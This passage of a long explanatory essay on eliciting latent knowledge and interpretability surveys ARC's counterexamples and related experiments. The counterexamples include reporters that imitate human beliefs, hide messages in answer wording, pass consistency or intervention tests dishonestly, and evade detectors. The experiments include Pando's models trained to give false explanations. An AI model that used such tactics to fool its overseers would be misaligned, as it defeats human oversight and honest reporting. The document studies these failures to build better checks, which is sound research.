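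Another penalty increases with how much of the predictor's computation a reporter uses. The predictor computes the predicted video last, so a reporter that needs the video is suspicious. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips. The direct translator can answer "gone" once the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip on camera, so the penalty would favour the translator.

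The breaker changes the order of events so that the thief first alters the camera to keep anyone from ever noticing anything, and steals the diamond only if that has worked. When the thief tampers with the camera, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that the owner will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it has established either the truth or the owner's future belief will therefore finish sooner than the direct translator, and it will answer "safe".

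Optimists often expect a model that learns honesty early to keep it, since later updates would only have to preserve it. Some entrants in ARC's contest built on this idea by proposing to train a series of gradually more capable predictors and penalise only the change from each reporter to the next. The method could fail if a predictor learned a second way to predict, such as tracking whole objects in the Game of Life as well as single cells. An honest reporter would need a complete new translation for the second way, even while the predictor gave it little weight, and simulating a person for that part alone might be a smaller change.

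### Reporters that satisfy a test without telling the truth

When a safe diamond and a stolen one produce the same video, only the direct translator gives different answers in the two cases. A developer might therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, a number from which a computer generates random-looking numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with equally reassuring videos, a careful person would put the chance of theft at 10% in each, and the diamond is gone in 100 of them. The direct translator answers "gone" in those 100 cases. The other reporter works out the person's 10% estimate, then uses irrelevant digits from the predictor's state to answer "gone" at random 10% of the time. It also answers "gone" about 100 times, but it catches only about 10 of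 the thefts and raises about 90 false alarms. Its answers vary exactly as much as the honest ones, so it earns the same reward. In the training cases, people are sure what happened, so the randomness doesn't affect its answers.

The most popular way around this was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be of little help. But a reporter could hide information in its wording, with "yes" meaning one thing to the second AI and "yes, it is" another. Developers could allow only short answers and require them to be consistent with each other. The reporter could then hide its message in answers about facts that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon or whether anyone tampered with the camera. ARC regarded this as a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and awarded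 prizes to proposals that could fail only in this way.

Consistency checks compare answers across similar cases. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both, while the human simulator abruptly switches from "gone" to "safe". Penalising sudden switches should therefore expose the human simulator.

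It is hard to decide which cases are close together. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change its state but would greatly change the world it described, so the honest reporter would be the one whose answers switched suddenly. More generally, a reporter could learn to look consistent under whatever checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive, and think that some check might still give direct translation a large advantage.

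### Hiding what the model knows about people

A human simulator needs a description of how people think, so developers could look for that description or try to keep the reporter from using it. Some contestants proposed training a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalising the reporter if it succeeded. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter is a scrambled human simulator. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so that people can run it but extract nothing else from it. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, the scrambled simulator may also take less than translating.

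Others would compress the predictor's state, keeping enough information to answer questions but too little to reconstruct the video. Without the video, the reporter couldn't work out what the owner would see. But the compressor could simulate the owner first and pass on only her conclusions. ARC wasn't sure that this was computationally feasible, and accepted that the proposal would make a bad reporter's task harder.

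*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that grew out of work with Christiano, examines a stranger idea. The model is chosen in two stages. The first stage specifies everything except how people think, leaving a human-sized hole, and includes both an honest output and one that predicts people's answers. The second stage fills the hole, and allows only fillings that make the two outputs agree. Write $K$ for the length of a description in bits and $H$ for the correct description of people. Under the post's approximations, filling the hole correctly costs

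$$K(H) - \min\{K(\theta) : \theta \text{ makes the two outputs agree}\}$$

In Christiano's made-up figures, the honest output takes 9,000 more bits to describe than the one that predicts people. If even the simplest imaginary person who agrees with the honest output takes 9,000 bits to describe, the requirement saves enough bits to offset that difference, and the direct translator would no longer be at a disadvantage on simplicity.

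But people don't understand every question, so one version of the proposal requires agreement only on questions they should be able to answer. A person who understands nothing can then fill the hole. That person meets the requirement automatically and takes very few bits to describe, so the saving almost vanishes. The post calls this problem "basically fatal" to that version.

All of these remedies failed in the game, but several would make the human simulator slower or more complicated, which might be enough in a real network for training to favor the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favored the direct translator. After some of their techniques dealt with the simplest counterexample, they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

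### When the model's categories aren't ours

Many of the counterexamples assume that the model's categories are so different from a person's that simulating her is easier than translating its categories into hers. An ontology is the set of things and categories that someone reasons with, and Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the search for the right match between two ontologies.

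They think a mismatch as clean as the one between atoms and solid objects is unlikely. A model might also predict society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which parts of the model's reasoning match no concept a person would recognise.

There may be more than one honest way to translate what a predictor has learned. Suppose the owner of the vault asks whether her diamond is damaged. The predictor tracks strain inside the crystal and predicts that the stone will split next year. The owner has never heard of strain, and every stone in the training data was either sound or visibly cracked. One translation counts a strained stone as damaged and another counts it as sound. Both match all her labels, and neither involves simulating her. ARC sets such borderline questions aside and asks only for correct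 answers in clear cases, such as when the diamond is no longer in the room. But a wrong answer to a borderline question could easily lead an overseer to approve a plan.

A more general objection comes from logic. Fitting a reporter to people's answers amounts to looking for a dictionary between their words and the predictor's internal states, and there is always some dictionary under which those answers are true. If the dictionary can be any size, it can list the right entry for each training case. "Diamond" might then correspond to the predictor's representation of eggs.

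A preference for short dictionaries quickly removes those that match the labels by accident. Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no features, unrelated to the question, each of which is "yes" half the time. The chance that a given feature matches 20 labels is $2^{-20}$, so about one of the million will match all of them by luck. There are about 500 billion pairs of features, and if each pair could also serve as an entry, about 39 labels would bring the expected number of lucky matches down to one. A few hundred labels would rule out very large numbers of simple dictionaries that match by accident.

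The objection is stronger against a dictionary that fits the labels for a reason. A reporter could predict the labeller's answer and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes this answer true. Such a reporter is the human simulator with an extra step, and no number of the labeller's answers will rule it out.

Developers could try to rule out wrong dictionaries by intervening on the predictor. They would change its state just enough for the reporter to switch its answer from "safe" to "gone", run the rest of the computation, and see whether the reporter's other answers changed sensibly. If "diamond" really meant eggs, those answers should look absurd. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter checks one small part of the predictor for signs of interference. When it finds some, it treats the change as an instruction to answer as if the diamond were gone, and simulates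 a person imagining that. Such a reporter seems contrived, and ARC doesn't claim that training would often produce one. But the example shows that a reporter can pass even an intervention test without translating honestly.

### Probes for truth, and models with planted errors

These arguments all concern imagined networks. Researchers study real ones with planted-truth tests, which are experiments on models built so that the experimenters know the correct explanation. Much of this work uses probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input.

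Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without any labels. They showed a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. The probe minimised

$$\big(p^+ + p^- - 1\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. The probe was trained without any answers from people, so it had no human answers to imitate.

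In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) pointed out that truth is only one of the properties that satisfy these conditions. Let $h$ be 1 if a character called Alice would answer "yes" and 0 if she would answer "no". A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has a loss of zero, whether or not Alice is right. In their experiments, the method tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. When they added a character's opinion to the text, it could find the opinion instead of the truth. So a probe trained without labels may still track what somebody believes.

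Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) later returned to using labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They introduced 12 datasets and trained models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so they knew both the true answer and the answer the model would give to Bob. Probes usually recovered the true answer from the activations, especially in the middle layers, even when the model's output was false.

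The best method, a standard statistical classifier applied to pairs like those of Burns and colleagues, recovered 89% of the gap in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, where accuracy is the chance of ranking a true statement above a false one. If the model's own answers scored 90% without Bob and 30% with him, a method that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 83% with him. On questions harder than those the classifier was trained on, it recovered 75%, which is encouraging for an overseer who can label only easy questions. But Bob's name simply switches the model from correct to incorrect answers, and a model that can answer correctly for everyone else is likely to keep the correct answer in its activations.

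*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) used a setup closer to the SmartVault. Its four text datasets include cases in which every measurement indicates success, and a detector must tell whether the outcome was good or something interfered with the measurements. The techniques that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left room for improvement. Such detectors might work because hidden tampering may resemble tampering that people can see, for instance by exploiting the same unknown facts about physics. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center expects that this resemblance will not hold in the worst case.

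### Pando

A test may also make a tool look useful when it isn't. If experimenters could have learned the planted secret by asking the model, success with a tool that reads activations doesn't show that the activations were needed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built the test in *Pando* to remove this ambiguity.

Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with about 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each input had ten named fields, such as colour or risk score, and each model followed its own randomly drawn decision tree that used one to four of the fields. For instance, a model might violate the policy if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

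Some models learned only to decide. Others also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, by naming the fields and thresholds in the planted rule. A third group learned to give false explanations, citing a second rule that shared no fields with the planted one. Trained this way, the model in the example might claim that it had violated the policy because the user was unauthorised.

For each model, an AI system saw ten decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule and GPT-4.1 applied it. Sometimes GPT-5.1 had only the ten decisions. In another condition it also read the model's explanations, which Zhong and colleagues obtained by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". In the remaining conditions it received the output of one interpretability tool instead:

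- Gradients measure how much a small change in each field would shift the model between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching is a related method that gives each field a relevance score.
- The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into the words that they favour.
- Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many separate features, with short descriptions that another model has written.
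- Circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another on the way to the output.

The figures below are the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
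| Relevance patching | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any tool. When they didn't, relevance patching added 4.7 points over the ten decisions alone, or 3.7 points if the explanations were false. Plain gradients added about 3 points. The other tools made almost no difference, although they had the same access to the model's activations. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the ranking within the weaker group means little.

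Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor, the gain in accuracy from adding $W$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ provides about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already provide. If a truthful explanation already determines every decision, $I$ is zero, and even a perfect tool can't improve the predictions.

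Relevance patching revealed more than prediction accuracy suggests. Zhong and colleagues also scored the fields named in each proposed rule, penalising both missing and unnecessary ones. In models without explanation training, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. But a rule that uses four fields can have 15 branching points, each with its own threshold, and ten examples are rarely enough to determine them all. For those rules, prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points across all the rules.

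To see why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave each field in the car models. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores and 19% for gradients, but only about 2% for the logit lens. Nearly half of the variation in logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens detected that the input mentioned a colour, whether or not colour affected the decision. This analysis didn't use GPT-5.1, so the failure isn't just due to a reader who couldn't interpret the output.

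An AI coding agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. It ran 78 experiments and gained 1 to 2 points of accuracy over relevance patching, without finding a new kind of signal.

A simple baseline program with no access to the activations took a majority vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanation training and 78.5% on those with false explanations, where relevance patching scored only slightly higher. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped nearly as much as looking inside the model, but an overseer of an ordinary model doesn't have that knowledge.

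### Models in which nobody planted anything

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. The warning seems fair, but planted rules may be unusually hard for some tools. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the original Gemma, before any rule was trained into it, so they may not have had a feature for "this field decides the answer". They might do better on knowledge a model acquired during its main training.

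Success on Pando may not carry over either, because every rule there used fields that appeared by name in the input. The bank's network might infer the neighbourhood from the applicant's street name, and gradients might then point to the street name without revealing that inference.

The false explanations were also easier to detect than some might be in practice. They cited a randomly drawn rule, which the ten decisions could contradict, and they lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by only about 2 points. A model trained on human approval might give the explanation its readers already expect, mainly when they have no decisions to compare it with.

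The experimenters also wrote every planted rule in terms of things like colours and risk scores, so the correct explanation existed in human words before training began. In ARC's hardest cases, the model's knowledge has no short human description, and nobody can plant such knowledge on purpose and keep an answer key. Experimenters can give labellers less information than they have themselves and check whether a method gets right what the labellers miss, but this check doesn't work for anything the experimenters would miss too.

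## Can an explanation be scored by how well people predict with it?

No one has a record of what an ordinary model knows to check an explanation against, but developers have the data it learned from. They can give a person an explanation and measure how well she predicts those data with it. Imitative generalisation, which ARC considered as a way to inform labellers, uses this test to train models. People must also find the explanation likely, and a model then learns to imitate the people who use it. Christiano first proposed the method as "learning the prior". In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes explains a simplified version that came out of work with Christiano at OpenAI, and considers it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

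### Huskies on snow and on grass

In Barnes's example, labellers must sort photographs of dogs by breed. They know what a breed is but can't recognise every breed. They have one set of photographs with correct labels, $D$, and need labels for a second set, $D'$. Every husky in $D$ is on snow, but some of the huskies in $D'$ are on grass.

A neural network trained on $D$ could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a husky is any picture with a lot of white in its lower half. Both rules fit $D$ equally well, but the second fails on huskies photographed on grass, much as the tank network would have failed on a cloudy day. Even a person who had never heard of huskies would find the second rule absurd, because breed names refer to dogs, not backgrounds. A prior is this kind of judgment about how probable a hypothesis is before seeing the data.

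Let $z$ be a text of instructions for labelling photographs. People supply two probabilities. $P_H(z)$ is how likely they think the text is to be correct before they see any labels, and $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is how likely they think label $y$ is for image $x$ if the text is correct. The method looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $D$ has 100 images and that people using either text give each correct label a probability of 0.95. In natural logarithms, the scores are:

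| | "A large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" | "A picture with a white lower half" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Log of the prior | −4.6 | −9.2 |
| Fit to the 100 labels | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Total | **−9.7** | −14.3 |

The two texts fit equally well, so only the prior separates them. The gap of 4.6 means the first text is 100 times as probable as the second.

Nobody could read every text that a computer might try, so models stand in for people during the search:

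1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and how probable various labels are given a text. Two models learn to predict these judgments.
2. A computer searches for the text with the highest total. As the search moves on, people judge some of the texts it has reached, and the developers retrain both models.
3. People read the winning text, $z^*$, and use it to label a random sample of $D'$.
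4. A third model learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest of $D'$.

By Bayes' rule, the total equals the log of the text's probability given the data, plus a constant. So $z^*$ is the text that a person would find most probable after studying all of $D$, though no one has to consider more than one image at a time. The text can also express doubt, for instance by giving two possible descriptions of a breed and the odds of each.

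The third model is trained on a random sample of the set it then labels, so it faces no distribution shift. The people who read the instructions handle the shift from snow to grass. In SmartVault terms, this model is a human simulator by design. The human simulator in SmartVault was dangerous because the person it simulated knew less than the predictor. Here the simulated person has read $z^*$, and if the search has worked, she knows what can be learned from the data.

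However, a random sample is mainly useful for estimating the average. If people label 1,000 photographs out of a million, the sample has about a 90% chance of including no pictures of a kind that makes up one in 10,000, even though $D'$ contains about 100 of them.

Barnes concedes that the example is unrealistic. A real team would give its labellers a guide to dog breeds, or let them study $D$ and make their own notes. The method is for data too numerous or complicated for people to learn from this way.

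### When the data outvote the prior

The prior enters the total once, but every image adds to the fit. Suppose that $D$ includes some husky puppies that are on snow like the rest but don't look much like wolves. People using the "white lower half" text might then give the correct labels an average probability of 0.955 instead of 0.95. Over 100 images, that adds about 0.5 to the text's score, far less than the 4.6 it needs. Over 1,000 images, it adds about 5.2, so the absurd text scores higher, and the labellers of $D'$ receive instructions to look for white pixels.

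Snow is a good clue in $D$, so Bayes' rule is working correctly here. A better text would state that huskies are wolf-like dogs and that whoever took these photographs found them on snow. It would predict the labels in $D$ at least as well, and a reader would know not to rely on snow when labelling a summer photograph, but the search has to find that text. People's common sense reliably rules out a bad hypothesis only when $z$ can express a sensible one that predicts the data about as well.

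### An oracle that explains itself

A simpler proposal would train an oracle, a model that answers questions, to make forecasts and explain them. Developers would reward correct forecasts and penalise explanations that sound suspicious. If $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the oracle gives to the correct answer, $e$ is its explanation and $A(e)$ is how acceptable people find it, the score is

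$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log Q(y \mid x) + A(e)$$

The explanation appears only in the second term. The oracle can therefore forecast from white pixels, give the explanation that huskies look like wolves, and score perfectly on both terms. It will then classify a husky on grass as not a husky, and no one could have anticipated that error from the explanation. The bank's second program had the same defect, since it wrote plausible reasons for refusals it had no part in.

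In imitative generalisation, $z$ appears in both terms because people must use it to make the predictions. If the text describes a wolf-like dog, its readers look for one on grass as well as on snow. This resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, except that people predict the data instead of a model's output. The question of whether the text is faithful to some network's hidden reasoning doesn't arise, because the labels for $D'$ come from people who followed the text.

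This holds only if people's predictions depend on the text. A labeller who already knows what a husky looks like may give the correct label a probability of 0.95 whatever instructions she reads. The fit is then the same for every text, so the search selects the one that people like best. Developers would need to measure how well people predict without $z$ before crediting $z$ with any of their accuracy.

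### Claims that the data never test

The same thing can happen to a single sentence in an otherwise useful text. Suppose the developers also want to know whether each breed is safe with small children, but $D$ contains only the names of breeds. "Huskies are gentle with children" and "huskies sometimes bite children" lead to the same predictions on $D$. If people give the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.3, a text with the first sentence scores 0.7 higher than the same text with the second, and more photographs would not change that difference.

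So $z^*$ depends partly on the data and partly on approval. More data reduce the influence of approval on the sentences that help people predict, but not on the other sentences.

If people judged probabilities perfectly, the search would leave out untested claims, because two claims together are never more probable than one of them alone, and so an extra sentence can't raise a text's prior. But people often find a detailed story more convincing than a bare one, so a search for high priors will tend to add such claims. The method still does what it is meant to do, since a person who had studied all of $D$ would have no better grounds for an opinion about huskies and children. But the overseer could be misled, because she reads tested and untested claims in the same confident prose. She could separate them with something like an erasure test, by deleting a sentence and checking whether people's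 predictions get worse. If the fit stays at −5.1 without the sentence, the data gave it no support.

Getting the prior from people is also difficult. Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask labellers for the probability of a whole text, and suggests training a model on their comparisons between pairs of texts. That model is in effect a reward model for hypotheses, and the search will find texts that it scores too highly. Retraining it during the search corrects its errors in predicting people's judgments, but not errors in the judgments themselves.

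Comparisons also show which text people find more plausible, but not by how much. If 98 of 100 labellers choose the "wolf-like dog" text, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of about 3.9, whether each of them thought it twice as likely or a thousand times as likely. The size of this lead matters because the method adds it to the fit, so developers would also have to ask labellers how much more likely they think the text is.

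### Text or an annotated network

Plain text is the easiest form of $z$ for a person to read, but a computer can't improve it through small adjustments the way training improves a network's parameters. Barnes suggests narrowing the search for a good text by training a model to imitate how people write candidate descriptions. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Explaining how to recognise a dog breed is probably harder than showing a few examples, and a text containing everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long. Diagrams would help with dogs, because people are good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help people follow instructions about how proteins fold.

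$z$ could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search would adjust the network and the notes together to maximise the sum of the prior that people give to the pair and the fit of the predictions they make with it. Developers could start from a network trained on $D$, which would contain many useful features.

Some parts of the network can then remain unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs. With text alone, this person would have to go through each picture pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are. Given a network whose notes identify detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, they could instead check which detectors are active and work out the label from those.

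But the notes may be wrong. If a part of the network detects snow but its note reads "husky", a person who trusts the note will still label every image in $D$ correctly. Barnes hopes the prior will catch this error, since people judge whether the network's structure makes sense given its notes. If they saw that a "snow detector" could activate the "husky detector" without any input from ears, tail or coat, they would reject the combination.

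That defence works only if the snow detector's note is accurate. If the note read "thick white fur", the structure would look sensible, and the labels in $D$ would not contradict it. A photograph of an empty snowfield would expose the error, because the supposed fur detector would respond to a picture with no animal in it. So the developers need data that test the notes on intermediate parts as well as the final label, and someone has to think to include pictures like the snowfield.

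### A text too long to read

$z$ might also be a text the size of a library, which people would consult with help from AI systems. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, passes them to AI assistants and combines their answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. With either method, a labeller could find the few passages relevant to a particular photograph and read only about dogs that resemble the one in it.

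Estimating the prior is harder, because it concerns the whole library at once. If a text made 1,000 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 0.004%. If it instead made one claim in 100 slightly different wordings, each with a 90% chance of being true, multiplying the chances would give about 0.003%, although the right answer is close to 90%. People therefore need to know how the claims depend on each other, but they can hold only a few in mind at a time.

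A judge who checks only a few claims at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a text makes three claims about two tosses of a fair coin: the first came up heads, the second came up heads, and the two results were different. Each claim has a probability of one half, and any two of them together have a probability of one quarter, but all three can't be true. If the third claim were that the results were the *same*, those probabilities wouldn't change, but all three claims would be true with probability one quarter. A judge who saw the claims only in pairs couldn't tell the impossible text from the possible one. Three claims are easy to check together, but the same construction works with larger groups, so a dishonest debater could spread a contradiction over more claims than any judge could consider at once.

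### Whether a short enough explanation exists

A trained network's parameters already summarise the data in a limited space, and $z$ only has to do as well as they do, which gives some reason for hope. But the network's summary doesn't have to be understandable to people. A text with one word for each parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, would take about 61 years to read without a break at 250 words a minute. Barnes sees whether a human-understandable version exists as a key challenge, which the method shares with Microscope AI, a proposal to learn from a network by inspecting it instead of using it directly.

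A shorter $z$ makes predictions less accurate. Someone with a few pages of background will usually predict less well than someone who has practised on the data for years, and a network trained directly on the data may beat both when the new cases resemble the old ones. Developers would then have to choose between better predictions that nobody understands and worse ones made by people who can state their reasons. The search may also take more compute than ordinary training, because it has to find $z$ and model its readers at the same time.

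### Models whose parameters are sentences

Researchers have built small systems that do part of this. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) replaced the numbers a classifier would normally learn for each new task with a sentence. They first trained a network, the interpreter, to judge how well an image matches a description such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle". To learn a new concept from four example images, the system proposed candidate descriptions and kept the one that let the interpreter predict the examples best. It then used that description to decide whether a fifth image matched.

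The system was right 70% of the time on test images, where guessing would score 50%. Two systems that learned from the same tasks without choosing a sentence scored 64% and 59%. When Andreas and colleagues gave the interpreter the true description, it scored 78%, so part of the remaining error came from choosing the wrong sentence. In another task, the system saw five words changed by some rule and had to change a sixth in the same way. It got 76% exactly right, against 62% for the best alternative. In these tests, requiring the hypothesis to be a sentence improved predictions, which suggests that human language can be a useful prior when examples are scarce.

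But the sentences rarely matched the true descriptions of the images, even when the predictions were correct. Sometimes the wording was ambiguous, and sometimes part of a description was enough for a correct prediction. If only one of the possible answers contains a circle, a sentence that mentions a circle is enough to identify it, even if the rest of the sentence is wrong. The reader was also a network, which may have responded to words differently from a person. A high prediction score therefore showed that a sentence was useful to that reader on those images, but didn't establish whether the sentence was true.

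*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) comes closer to the formula for $z^*$. A language model proposes hypotheses in ordinary sentences, and the method weighs each one by its prior and by how well it accounts for the examples. Fitting the prior to people's judgments made the system generalise more like people and raised average accuracy on the concept-learning tasks. Those tasks came from experiments on human learning, so they favour a human prior, and the results don't measure how well the method would work on patterns that no person would think of.

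A language model may also write hypotheses that depend little on the data. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, asked models for rules to identify, for example, fake hotel reviews, funny Reddit posts or pneumonia in chest X-rays. GPT-4o's best rules were right 68.6% of the time on average over five tasks, whether it saw 30 labelled examples or none. When Liu and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the examples supported the opposite rule, the average fell only to about 65%. Rules that followed the swapped labels should have scored well below 50%.

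The rules mostly came from the models' prior assumptions about the subject, although they looked like findings from the examples. Nine people compared pairs of rules and slightly preferred those the model wrote without any examples, so human approval would not have corrected the problem. Ranking the rules by their accuracy on separate data and asking the model to improve the best ones helped a little, raising the average to about 70%. Imitative generalisation similarly uses data to choose among hypotheses that something else has proposed. It would give a low score to a rule that ignored the swapped labels, but it could choose a better one only if the search had proposed it. The models tested were from 2024 and worked on familiar subjects, and newer ones may make more use of the examples.

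### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People could already state all these hypotheses. The harder test is whether people can learn concepts from a model that they don't already have. Chess allows such a test because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play at a superhuman level without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts nonetheless correspond to patterns in its internal activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

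AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a position where it preferred one continuation to another, Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ in the space of its activations that separated the two:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot a_t^{+} \ge v \cdot a_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $a_t^{+}$ and $a_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and rejected continuations, respectively. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, makes most entries zero, which keeps the concept simple. Other positions that meet the same condition serve as examples of the concept.

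Schut and colleagues next tested whether the examples could teach a student, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. That requirement removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Training on a concept's examples improved the student's choices in positions it had not seen much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. A second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, keeping only those that patterns from AlphaZero's games described better than patterns from human games did. Together, the two filters kept about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

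Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
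| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then put it on that square. The pawn move made it possible to sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

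Orgad and colleagues count the study among the few in interpretability that propose a concrete use and test it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that, with four participants, it is a proof of concept. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think that players who routinely search for unobvious ideas are less likely to be affected this way. They trained the weaker program on unrelated positions for comparison, but they had no group of grandmasters study such positions, so the study doesn't show how much of the grandmasters' gain came from the concepts.

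The grandmasters' $z$ was a handful of positions with AlphaZero's continuations. Studying these improved their predictions, which is what the fit half of the formula measures. The other half can't be applied, because a set of examples contains no claim that a person could find plausible or absurd. In chess this hardly matters, since AlphaZero's results are reason enough to take its moves seriously. But someone overseeing a system that plans hospital budgets might learn from examples to predict its next proposal correctly and still be unable to state the principle behind it, let alone object to it.

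Schut and colleagues tried to describe some of the concepts, but warn that their descriptions may not capture them fully. They also drew a graph, as a starting point, linking the new concepts to ones that already have names. They think a truly new concept may need a new word, because any description in existing language will make it sound familiar.

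## Can a model's internal state be put into words truthfully?

Researchers showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts through example positions, but an overseer would find sentences more useful. Several research groups now train verbalisers, models that describe another model's internal activations in words.

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. The next layer works from that activation and those of earlier tokens. An activation can contain things the model hasn't written yet, such as the rhyme it will use at the end of the next line. But nobody has a set of correct descriptions of activations to check against, so anyone who trains a verbaliser to describe them has to decide how to score its sentences.

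### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations along with a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers in words. Its developers train it on questions whose answers they already know, perhaps because they wrote the instructions that the other model was following. For activations $h$, a question $q$ and a known answer $a$, the loss is

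$$-\log P(a \mid q, h)$$

so an answer key does the scoring.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the activations get into the oracle. The oracle and the model under study (the target) are copies of one model with different small add-ons. The oracle's prompt includes a row of placeholder tokens. At an early layer, a program adds the target's activation $h_k$ to the oracle's own activation $r_k$ at each placeholder:

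$$\tilde r_k = r_k + s\,\|r_k\|\,\frac{h_k}{\|h_k\|}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of $h_k$, and $\|r_k\|$ rescales it to a length the oracle normally processes. The strength $s$ is usually 1. Standard training uses about a million constructed examples, including questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the tokens around the saved activations.

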